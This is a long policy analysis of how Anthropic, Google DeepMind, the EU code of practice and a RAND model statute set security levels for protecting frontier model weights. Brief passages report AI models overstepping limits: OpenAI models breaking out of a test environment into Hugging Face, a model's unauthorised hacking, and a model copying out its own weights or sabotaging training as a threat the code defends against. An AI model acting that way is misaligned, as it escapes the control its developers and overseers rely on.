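In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in effect since July, as current on 2 December.

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. It now uses these levels only to describe protections it already has. It found lists of controls too rigid for future models, so it instead asks developers for a strong argument that particular kinds of people could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model.

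The argument must cover more capable people as models become more capable. For the basic weapons threshold, it must cover individuals and fairly small teams, and the suggested security is precautions against opportunistic theft. The next threshold is a model that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to create a new weapon. At that threshold, the argument must cover well-resourced groups, and Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at around RAND's SL4. For automated AI research, it must cover teams backed by top-tier states, again with security at around SL4.

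This last threshold again covers insiders. Even malicious employees with the highest level of access must not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe, and Anthropic explicitly says the controls should bind the chief executive. This description of inside attackers is much broader than any in ASL-3.

But the suggested level, SL4, doesn't quite fit the description of the outside attacker. SL4 does not cover a state that gives the theft top priority, so if "top-tier states" includes such a state, a developer with SL4 security would lack the strong argument that Anthropic asks for.

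Anthropic's requirement would also depend on who joins a credible, industry-wide safety regime, because it would be set by the strongest plausible attackers outside that regime. Members would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. If the United States and China both joined, for example, an American developer might need to plan only for weaker attackers. This would save money, but the developer's defences would not be designed to stop a member that secretly broke the rules.

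The May 2025 version said that a model able to accelerate AI research dramatically would need at least an ASL-4 standard, strong enough to protect the weights from state-level attackers. The rewrite made this protection a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic's own plan for such models includes ambitious research projects on stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, and a system that logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for security threats, including insiders. Anthropic had launched the research projects by April 2026. A commitment to do research is much easier to keep than a commitment to stop a state, though the research may eventually produce better defences.

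### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has recommended a RAND-based security level for each dangerous ability since February 2025 (Google DeepMind 2025). The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, also gives a reason for each recommendation (Google DeepMind 2026).

| What the model can do | Level | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
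|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | A leak could be very damaging, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to steal as well as an OC3 group |
| Give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ | States may want the model, but automated defences and social adaptation would limit the harm, so the cost to innovation of higher security is probably not justified |
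| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Substantially accelerate AI progress compared with historical rates | 3 | A thief could build stronger models, but the acceleration depends on whole systems of models and workflows as well as the weights |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous abilities |

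Google DeepMind created Level 2+ by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2. These measures include background checks, an insider-risk team and practice attacks that imitate sophisticated hackers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, described the new level as a higher bar for misuse risks.

These extra attackers are nearly the same as those RAND assigned to SL3, but Google DeepMind promised less protection against them. RAND's goal is to "likely thwart" them, while Google DeepMind wrote only that its added measures were designed to address the risks from them.

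Google DeepMind chose the security level for weapons by considering whether the people who would misuse the model could also steal it. This overlooks the possibility that a skilled criminal group could steal the weights and sell them to terrorists who lack its hacking ability. Level 2+ offers some protection against this because it covers well-resourced non-state groups, but a state could also steal the weights and pass them on. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind acknowledged that states might want the model but chose not to require protection against them because of the cost. Someone who doubts that defenders will adapt quickly has good reason to reject that trade-off.

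The levels refer to RAND's goals, not its sample systems. A Google model at Level 3 should resist the attackers that RAND assigned to SL3, but Google doesn't need RAND's suggested number of security staff or its specific limits on outgoing data. This leaves room for better methods but makes it harder to check whether a model meets its level.

Google DeepMind also does not have to reach the recommended level. It may continue with a model if it judges the existing security adequate, for instance because similar models elsewhere have the same security, or if it thinks the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. If every developer judged its security by comparison with the others, they could all stay at the same low level and still call it adequate.

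### One threshold, two attackers

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both worry about models that speed up AI research, because a thief could use one to build something more powerful. Google DeepMind gives no figure for a "substantial" acceleration. Anthropic looks for a doubling, meaning two years of progress at the old pace in one year, and it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the change. If computing power and efficiency each tripled in a normal year, the combined gain would be 9-fold, and a doubled pace would make it 81-fold.

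Suppose Larkfield's model has raised the pace of progress to 1.8 times the historical rate, which Larkfield considers substantial. Google DeepMind's framework would recommend Level 3 security, so Larkfield should be able to stop crime syndicates and insiders. The model would not yet meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research, so under that framework Larkfield would keep the security required for the model's other abilities.

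If the pace rises to 2.1 times the historical rate, Google DeepMind's recommendation stays at Level 3, but under Anthropic's policy Larkfield should now have a strong argument that even teams backed by top-tier states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. The two frameworks therefore recommend protecting the same model against very different attackers, and which framework is stricter depends on a modest difference in a figure that is hard to measure. The two companies' recommendations converge again at about SL4 once AI can do the work of entire research teams at a comparable cost.

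Anthropic has already had to apply this threshold. Its August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that METR, which had access to a private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

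On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Some of the forecasts remain confidential, as Zinner pointed out, so outsiders cannot fully judge the decision.

Anthropic has determined that it has reached the point where it believes the industry should defend model weights against top-tier states. Its policy requires the research projects, the logging and the other measures in the company's own plan, but does not require Anthropic to have such a defence in place. Stronger promises apply only under certain conditions. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that crosses the threshold, or will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong safety argument. If all its competitors with such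 models have strong protections, it will match or exceed them, and again delay if necessary. Neither promise to delay applies in a close race where some competitors have weak protections, which may be the most likely case.

### How outsiders have graded the frameworks

The largest assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, published in December 2025. They scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, quotations from the framework and their reasoning. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

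The assessment covers security under risk treatment, where the median score was 21%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company that has not decided what chance of theft is acceptable cannot explain why it should defend against organised crime but not against more capable attackers.

The researchers scored companies' documents and did not test their defences. They looked more at whether commitments existed than at how good they were, and cautioned that companies' practice might differ from their documents. A developer with excellent security but a vague framework would score badly. The grades also predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, so they are better evidence of how little the industry had promised by 2025 than of how the two companies compare now.

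*Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier developers' actual security at roughly SL3, an informed estimate with no published test behind it. The essay pointed to a breach in April 2026, when unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day the company announced its limited release. The breach shows that a restriction on using the model failed, but not that the model's weights were vulnerable to theft.

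The essay also said that the frameworks could miss some internal models. Developers keep versions without safeguards for testing, and for research they train versions to behave badly. These models may never go through the tests that would trigger stronger security, because nobody plans to release them. The essay proposed that any internal model more dangerous than the company's best public one should have security that can stop an OC4 attacker.

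The companies do most of the judging themselves. Google tests its infrastructure with simulated attacks, and its internal governance bodies review its framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report. An outside expert must review the full report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but that review does not cover whether the results were good enough.

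### Who can change the attacker

The main objection to these frameworks is that a company can choose an attacker it already expects to defeat and drop one that becomes inconvenient. The timing of Anthropic's change on insiders is the clearest example. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but it saved itself work by deciding that the work was unnecessary. Companies also revise their frameworks upwards, as Google DeepMind did with Level 2+, so the strongest form of the objection is that nobody outside the company has to approve its choices.

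SaferAI found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. It also warned that companies that measure their risk against competitors' could lower their standards together. Anthropic publishes its policy changes and the reasons for them, so outsiders can dispute them. Its board must approve the changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission. The policy is still voluntary, and outsiders have no vote on changes to it.

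Both companies reply that strong security does little good if only one developer has it. Suppose, using invented percentages, that five developers have equally capable models and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights to a state in a given year. If these chances are independent, the state has about a 67% chance of getting at least one model. That chance falls to about 60% if only Larkfield cuts its risk to 2%, and to about 10% if all five developers do. Larkfield would pay the full cost of its security for a small public benefit, which is why Google DeepMind wrote that the whole field must adopt Level 4.

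This argument depends on the models being equally capable. If Larkfield's model is a year ahead of the others, a thief who wants a model that capable has to steal it from Larkfield, and Larkfield's spending cuts the risk from 20% to 2%. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead follows this logic. A company near the front should therefore check whether its competitors' models would serve a thief just as well before using their weak security as an excuse.

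Anthropic adds that a careful developer that pauses alone may fall behind, lose its influence and leave the least careful companies to set the pace of development. This risk is real, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company would lose its influence or only some sales.

Feasibility is also a problem. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests and safeguards future models will need, and Google DeepMind expects the measures behind each level to change substantially. This is a good reason not to fix a list of controls years in advance, but a weaker reason to leave the attacker unspecified, since a company could commit to stopping a certain attacker and keep changing how it does so. If it then found the goal unreachable, it would have to say so publicly.

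In November 2026 Anthropic, acting alone, delayed a new model by six weeks and limited its employees' use of it (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company wanted better filters against misuse and better control over the model's own unauthorised actions, such as hacking. The filters would not stop someone who had stolen the weights from misusing the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he hoped the example would influence other companies, and he favoured a law that could block the training and release of new models until developers had matching safeguards.

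## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

Developers can rewrite their own frameworks, but they must comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities, and the Act presumes it in any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Article 55 does not specify which attackers this security must stop, so if an intelligence service stole Larkfield's weights, Larkfield and the regulator would have to argue about the meaning of "adequate".

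The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to write the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* and published the final version on 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security, which gives developers one way to comply with Article 55. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would need the chapter. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's training threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to keep the rules focused on frontier models.

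### The security goal

A company that signs the code must define a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and "other expected threat actors". The company must also take into account its models' current and expected capabilities.

The code doesn't specify a budget, team size or skill level for any of these attackers. A company could name either an amateur with $1,000 or a ten-person crime syndicate, since both are non-state outsiders. The main limit on its choice is the purpose of the commitment, which is to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release "acceptable". A company whose model could help someone build a weapon would struggle to call those risks acceptable if its defences kept out only amateurs.

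However, the company also sets the criteria for what risk is acceptable. It must define measurable tiers of model capability, justify how it uses them, and leave a safety margin. These requirements still improve on most voluntary frameworks, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marked down for being vague about how much risk the company would tolerate.

The code treats the model as a possible insider. Signatories must guard against a model that copies its own weights out of the company or sabotages training, for example by running the model in an isolated environment. RAND's categories, by contrast, describe operations by people.

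An appendix then lists 25 security objectives, each with one or more measures for achieving it. They fall into five groups:

- **General security:** multifactor login, email filtering, rules on portable drives and regular software updates.
- **Stored weights:** a register of every copy, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, strong encryption and restricted entry to data centres.
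- **Access to weights in use:** authorisation only for the people and software that need it, with a check at least every six months, and limits on how fast data can leave.
- **Insiders:** background checks, staff training, isolation of models and checks for tampering with training data.
- **Assurance:** simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, integrity tests for staff and a team that responds to intrusions.

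A signatory may replace a listed measure but must still achieve the objective behind it. For example, the code calls for keeping encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip built into a computer. Larkfield could keep them on a separate, dedicated device instead if it explained why the stored weights would be just as hard for a thief to decrypt. It could also phase in its defences as a model becomes more capable.

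The code therefore combines a list of controls with named attackers, and each makes up for some weaknesses in the other. It calls for Larkfield to limit the number of people with direct access to the weights but gives no number. Cutting the figure from 40 engineers to 35 might satisfy that control, but it would not meet the security goal if any of the 35 could still take a bribe and copy the weights. The code is weaker on outside review because it calls for independent security reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate, a judgement the company is likely to make in its own favour.

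A model is exempt from all of these requirements if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. But a model can be less capable overall and still be better at one dangerous task, such as designing pathogens, and the exemption does not specify how to compare models in that case.

### How SL3 entered the code and left it

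The drafters published three drafts before the final version, and two of them named RAND's SL3, the security level that should stop crime syndicates and insiders.

| Version | Attackers named | RAND level | Role of the listed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Only insiders, as people to screen for | None | Possible examples |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Highly motivated, well-resourced non-state actors, including insiders | SL3, with SL4 or above encouraged for companies that expect state attackers | Required |
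| Third draft, March 2025 | Well-resourced, motivated non-state adversaries, including human and AI insiders | At least SL3 or equivalent, and at least SL4 for companies that reasonably foresee OC4 attackers | Illustrative examples |
| Final version, July 2025 | Non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers | None | Required unless an alternative achieves the same objective |

The first draft was published on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The draft did not specify a level of security, but included questions for readers about which cybersecurity standards should apply and how they should differ from those in other fields.

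The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) proposed the "RAND SL3 benchmark". It described the attackers to stop and listed many measures that signatories would have to take, including frequent reviews by an accredited outside firm. The drafters wrote that they considered this level appropriate and expected comments on it.

They received 336 responses to that draft. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explained that, in response to complaints about prescriptive measures, it focused on the SL3 goal and let companies choose how to reach it. It would also have required SL4 defences from any company that could reasonably foresee an OC4 attack, the kind that a leading cyber power can run routinely. The second draft had only encouraged these defences.

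The final version dropped both levels. It cites RAND's report only in the rules on reporting, as an example of guidance that a company might compare its measures with. The second and third drafts protected unreleased "algorithmic insights" as well as weights, but the narrower final commitment covers the model and its infrastructure and does not mention insights.

It is unclear why SL3 was dropped. In their July 2025 statement, the chairs referred to difficult trade-offs and legal constraints but did not discuss the change, and no developer or civil society group seems to have published a comment on it. It may have been hard to derive a single minimum for every covered model from a law that requires only "adequate" protection. RAND had also cautioned that its benchmarks were not a compliance regime. Companies had an obvious interest in a cheaper rule, but that alone does not show that their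 lobbying caused the change.

The third draft would have required stronger security for any model with systemic risk that Google DeepMind protects at Level 2+, because that level falls short of SL3. Level 2+ does cover the non-state outsiders and insiders that the final version names. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes employees with access to the weights from the attackers it must stop. That exclusion would have been hard to defend under the third draft, because SL3 covers such insiders. The final version requires a company to include "insider threats" but does not specify which insiders.

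### What Larkfield would have to write to leave states out

Suppose the developer Larkfield has signed the code and is about to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. It plans to stop a criminal group that has $1 million, a bribed engineer and use of the model itself, but it wants to leave foreign intelligence services out of its security goal.

The code has no procedure for excluding an attacker. But every signatory must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it releases a model. (The Office can allow up to 15 extra business days if it gets an interim version.) Larkfield's report would need to contain:

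1. **The goal itself.** Larkfield lists the criminals, the engineer and the model. It also needs a reason for not expecting a state to attack, because any expected attacker belongs in the goal.
2. **The defences.** It describes all its security measures, how they meet the goal, and how far they match international standards or guidance such as RAND's report. It might write that they correspond roughly to SL3.
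3. **Any substitutions.** It justifies each alternative to a listed measure, such as the separate device for encryption keys.
4. **The remaining risk.** It gives a detailed justification for accepting the systemic risks of the model. If theft by a state is one source of those risks, the justification has to cover it, including the safety margin.
5. **What would change its mind.** It describes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, such as a government warning that a state is after its weights.

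For the fourth item, Larkfield might estimate (with invented figures) a 3% chance that a state tries to steal the model this year, a 50% chance that the attempt succeeds, and a 2% chance that the stolen copy then contributes to a catastrophe. The product is 0.03%, or about one chance in 3,300 a year. The code sets no maximum, so Larkfield would justify this figure using its own criteria. The code also allows verbal ratings, such as "moderate", instead of figures.

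Because the security goal covers only "expected" attackers, Larkfield can leave states out if it has good grounds to think that none will attack. Its case is much weaker if it thinks a state probably will attack but would be too expensive to stop, since an attacker it foresees is expected whatever the defence costs. Larkfield might reply that a state with its own weapons laboratories would gain little from the model, as Anthropic argued about its ASL-3 models. That could help to show that the risk is acceptable, but on a literal reading the state would still belong in the goal. The security commitment gives no probability at which an attacker becomes "expected", but Larkfield has a reasonable case for leaving states out if the chance of an attack is 3%, and probably doesn't if it is 30%.

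Suppose that four months after the release, a government agency warns Larkfield that a state's hackers have broken into one of its suppliers. Larkfield raises its estimate of the chance of an attempt from 3% to 60%, which increases the yearly risk twentyfold, to 0.6%. It must then update the report and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. It must also either add the state to its goal, which would mean far stronger defences, or find a convincing reason not to. If it can no longer call the risk acceptable, the code requires it to take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model until it has improved its defences. Withdrawing the model would leave the weights on Larkfield's servers but let Larkfield move them somewhere more isolated.

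Larkfield could send all this through a secure channel, so the public might never learn which attackers it had chosen. The AI Office would normally see the whole report, but a company may black out passages if national security law requires it. An American developer that learned of a state's plans in a classified briefing might have to black out the passage that explains its choice of attacker.

### Who signed, and what a signature means

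Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the other signatories are smaller firms, and the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

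xAI signed that chapter alone and accused the rest of the code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. It therefore accepted the security commitment in full. Meta refused to sign anything, on the grounds that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". No Chinese developer was on the first list.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act applies either way. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories can rely on it and expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. Meta, which did not sign, has to show by other means that its security is adequate, and Article 55 does not require it to name an attacker in doing so. The preamble to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* said that adherence was not conclusive evidence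 of compliance and that the code could be a bridge to a formal European standard.

The code goes well beyond some signatories' own policies. OpenAI and Amazon, whose 2025 frameworks named no particular attacker, must now tell a regulator which attackers their security is meant to stop. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, days before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety and security work matched the code.

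### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's rules for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Since then it has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

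If Larkfield had a turnover of €2 billion, its maximum fine would be €60 million. In the invented example near the start, a security measure cost $200 million a year more than it was worth to the developer, so a fine of that size would not make the measure worthwhile. Losing access to the European market might make it worthwhile. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall cannot retrieve stolen weights, so these powers are useful against theft mainly as a threat to developers before it happens.

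The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Whistleblowers can report violations through a confidential channel, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer's cybersecurity, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Without these channels, the Office may depend on what developers choose to disclose. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

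The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The code's chairs had called for an AI safety unit of 100, with better pay and faster hiring. Judging whether a company could stop a crime syndicate takes rare expertise, and the same staff also have to examine biological, cyber and other risks. The steps reported so far are requests and warnings, and none shows whether a particular developer has designed its security to stop strong enough attackers.

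### A partial adoption

Unlike a list of controls or a general duty of care, the code requires companies to specify attackers, including two kinds that must appear in every security goal. But unlike with a nuclear design basis threat, companies describe the attackers themselves, and the AI Office only reviews the result. The two required kinds are also so broad that a weak goal and a demanding one could have the same wording.

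The third draft came much closer than the final version to a full attacker-specified requirement. It used SL3 to commit every signatory to defending against an adversary with a stated number of people, amount of time and budget, and it made defence against states compulsory once a company could foresee state attackers. The final version is more flexible because it needs no amendment when RAND's figures go out of date. A company can revise which attackers it plans for every time it updates a report, though whether it chooses more capable ones depends largely on the regulator.

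The AI Office is well placed to press for this. It receives every signatory's goal and can notice when one company plans for much weaker attackers than another with a similar model. It also chairs a taskforce of signatories that aims for consistent application of the code. The code's chairs wanted the office to issue continuing guidance and to review the chapter about every two years. If that guidance treated OC4 operations as "expected" for the most capable models, signatories would have to include state attackers in their goals, and much of what the third draft required would return without any change to the code.

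## RAND's model statute for defending against nation-states

The EU's code of practice lets each company describe the attackers it will stop. In a 2025 RAND study, Mitch and colleagues outlined an American law under which the government would describe them instead. SAFE-AI (Securing Advanced Frontier Environment—AI) is a plan for a statute, with a few lines of sample wording. It was one of three possible regimes in the study, and they did not recommend it over the other two. They thought the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers expect frontier AI to become.

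### What the law would require

Congress would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into a regulator called the AI Safety and Security Institute. The center is a Commerce Department body that evaluates models by agreement with their developers. The new institute would set security requirements, inspect developers and punish violations. The president would appoint a five-member board, subject to Senate approval, to oversee the institute's major decisions.

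Every covered developer would have to implement a fixed set of baseline controls. These would draw on AI security standards that NIST, the federal standards agency, had not finished when the study appeared. According to a footnote, the baseline could roughly match SL3, RAND's level for stopping crime syndicates and insiders.

Developers of the largest models would also have to meet outcome-based standards. The sample standard would require them to "prevent sophisticated nation-state actors" from accessing model weights without permission, copying them out or tampering with them. Tampering calls for some separate defences, because a limit on outgoing data does not stop an intruder from secretly altering a model in place.

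Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, would determine how much of this applies. The board would set the thresholds, and the study offers these as an illustration:

| Tier | Training compute | Security required | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Baseline controls and outcome-based standards against nation-states | Regular audits, government penetration tests, continuous reporting |
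| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁶ operations | Baseline controls | Yearly audits |
| 3 | Fewer than 10²³ operations | Baseline controls | Registration and self-certification |

Developers in the top two tiers would also study the weaknesses in their systems, staffing and supply chains, then submit a plan for the institute to assess.

The table's bottom tier has no lower limit, so read literally, it would require a start-up with a tiny model to meet a baseline that may resemble SL3. RAND's sample SL3 system has at least two dozen security staff. Mitch and colleagues clearly meant small developers to have lighter duties, so the regulations would need to give them either a simpler baseline or an exemption.

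### Inspections and penalties

Developers would report significant security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them and summarise lesser ones every quarter. Inspectors would visit sites, interview staff and compare what they found with the approved plan. Employees could report violations confidentially.

The National Security Agency or CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, could carry out the penetration tests, in which a friendly team tries to break in. Some government teams use classified intelligence to imitate particular foreign spy agencies, and they can work for longer than commercial testers. CISA once spent eight months attacking a federal agency as a sophisticated state would, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. Even that effort falls far short of a standard state operation in RAND's OC4 category, which has 100 people working for a year. Government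 testers are also scarce, and CISA lost some of its own in early 2025.

A developer that failed an inspection would usually have 30 days to fix a critical failure, or 90 days to fix a moderate one, before it was fined. If it missed the deadline, the example penalties range from $100,000 for violations such as a late incident report to $10 million for repeatedly neglecting core controls. Fines for systemic failures or wilful negligence would start at $10 million, with perhaps another $5 million for each day they continued. Total fines could not exceed about 2% of annual revenue.

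For Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, annual revenue of $2 billion would make the cap $40 million, which the daily penalties would reach in six days. Like the EU's maximum fine, the cap is well below the $200 million a year it would take to change the developer's decision in the earlier example. The institute could also halt the training or release of models until the developer fixed the problem, which is a much stronger threat than the fines. If Larkfield had to shut down its whole service, it would lose about $5.5 million in revenue a day, or more than $200 million in 37 days.

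The grace period would let Larkfield return to good standing without paying anything, even after a state stole its weights, if Larkfield repaired within 30 days the weakness that the state had used. American regulators of chemical plants, health care and cloud services have also preferred repair to punishment. That approach works well for weaknesses found before a theft, but not for those found afterward.

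### How strong a state?

A second footnote sets SL3 and SL4 as the targets for the outcome-based standards, which makes the nation-state requirement much weaker than the sample wording. SL3 is not meant to stop states, and the baseline may already provide it. SL4 should stop most OC4 operations, but not all, and it does not cover OC5.

Suppose Larkfield trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and protects it at SL4, with the institute's approval. A foreign government then steals the weights after spending several years and $1 billion on the effort. Larkfield has broken the law under the sample wording, because a sophisticated state got the weights, but it has complied under the footnote. The penalty table also lists "compromised sensitive systems" among the critical violations, so Larkfield could be fined $10 million or more for a theft that its approved defences were not meant to stop.

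The footnote sets the more realistic goal, since RAND's 2024 report held that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A statute could adopt that goal by requiring developers to stop most OC4 operations and making the government responsible for anything stronger, much as nuclear rules do with attacks by enemy states. The one advantage of the absolute wording is that the institute could demand more as defences improved without going back to Congress. But under that wording, a developer could not know whether it was obeying the law until it had suffered an attack.

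### Training compute as the trigger

Mitch and colleagues used compute as a stand-in for the breadth and depth of a model's abilities. Compute is practical because a developer can estimate it before training and so know in advance which rules will apply. Other rules had already used compute thresholds. The EU's is 10²⁵ operations, and Kumar and Manning (2025) pointed out in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the US government's AI Diffusion Framework used 10²⁶ to identify the models it would control.

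The 10²⁶ threshold now looks badly placed. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, these counts include the later stages of training, so a narrow way of counting does not explain the low totals.

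Individually, those models would fall into Tier 2. Anthropic would have to provide the baseline controls and a yearly audit, but not defence against states or government penetration tests. Yet in November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had reached the point at which its own policy recommends protecting weights against teams backed by top-tier states. The statute, though written to defend against states, could therefore fail to require that protection for a model that warrants it under the company's voluntary policy.

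The result might differ if tiers are assigned to developers rather than models. Mitch and colleagues wrote of assigning "labs" to tiers according to the models they build, and a reply to backslashN's post noted that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to exceed 10²⁶. One such model would put Anthropic in Tier 1. The institute might then demand protection against states for everything Anthropic keeps, though the outline leaves unclear whether it could. A company that kept all its models below the threshold would avoid Tier 1 either way.

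More companies will be able to do that as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving about every eight months. If Larkfield trained a Tier 1 model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, a competitor could match it eight months later with 6 × 10²⁵, which would put the competitor in Tier 2. After two years, 1.5 × 10²⁵ would be enough. Only Larkfield would have to plan for spies, even though a spy would gain the same abilities from any of the three models.

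Lowering the threshold is the obvious remedy, but it would bring in many more models. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Many of these would be well behind the frontier by then, and defending them all against states would waste money. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to either handle many models or raise their thresholds over time. However, better efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, so no schedule of increases or cuts will suit every model.

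Changes in training methods have also weakened the link between compute and ability. When the EU drafted its AI Act, the initial stage of training took 90–99% of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now also rely on distillation, artificial training data and extra training in reasoning, and regulators often don't count the compute these use. If Larkfield trained a small model on a large model's outputs, the small model could gain much of the large one's ability with little compute counted toward it.

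*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggested that regulators use compute only to pick out models for closer examination, then use test results to help decide which safeguards each model needs. SAFE-AI sets the level of security from compute alone. Adding a testing step would catch a dangerous model trained with relatively little compute, provided that the first threshold was low enough. It would also lead to disputes about test results, like the one over whether Anthropic's July 2026 models had already doubled the pace of AI research. Testing still seems worthwhile, because defending against states is expensive and the requirement to do so should depend on what a thief would gain.

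### Procurement and certification as alternatives

The other two regimes would not need a new law. Under SecureAI, the White House budget office would require developers to meet security standards before federal agencies could use their models. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, would authorise developers after an outside assessment. Authorisation might last two years, and FedRAMP could suspend or revoke it.

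The Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO) would be an industry consortium whose members would write the standards, accredit the auditors and publish a list of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to follow the rules. The worst sanctions would be losing certification and having the consortium publish the violation.

Mitch and colleagues rated the options as follows, with "heavy" here standing for a poor score on minimising the burden.

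| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | High | High | Heavy |
| SecureAI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| FASSO | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |

They also considered voluntary collaboration without any common standard, which they rated low for both security and compliance.

SecureAI names a stronger attacker than SAFE-AI. It would require the equivalent of SL5 for models that analyse Secret or Top Secret data, and SL4 for those that handle law enforcement or critical infrastructure data. SAFE-AI still gets the higher rating for security because it would cover every developer above the threshold, while SecureAI would cover only those that want federal business. A company that found SL5 too expensive could turn down the classified work and leave the security of its weights unchanged.

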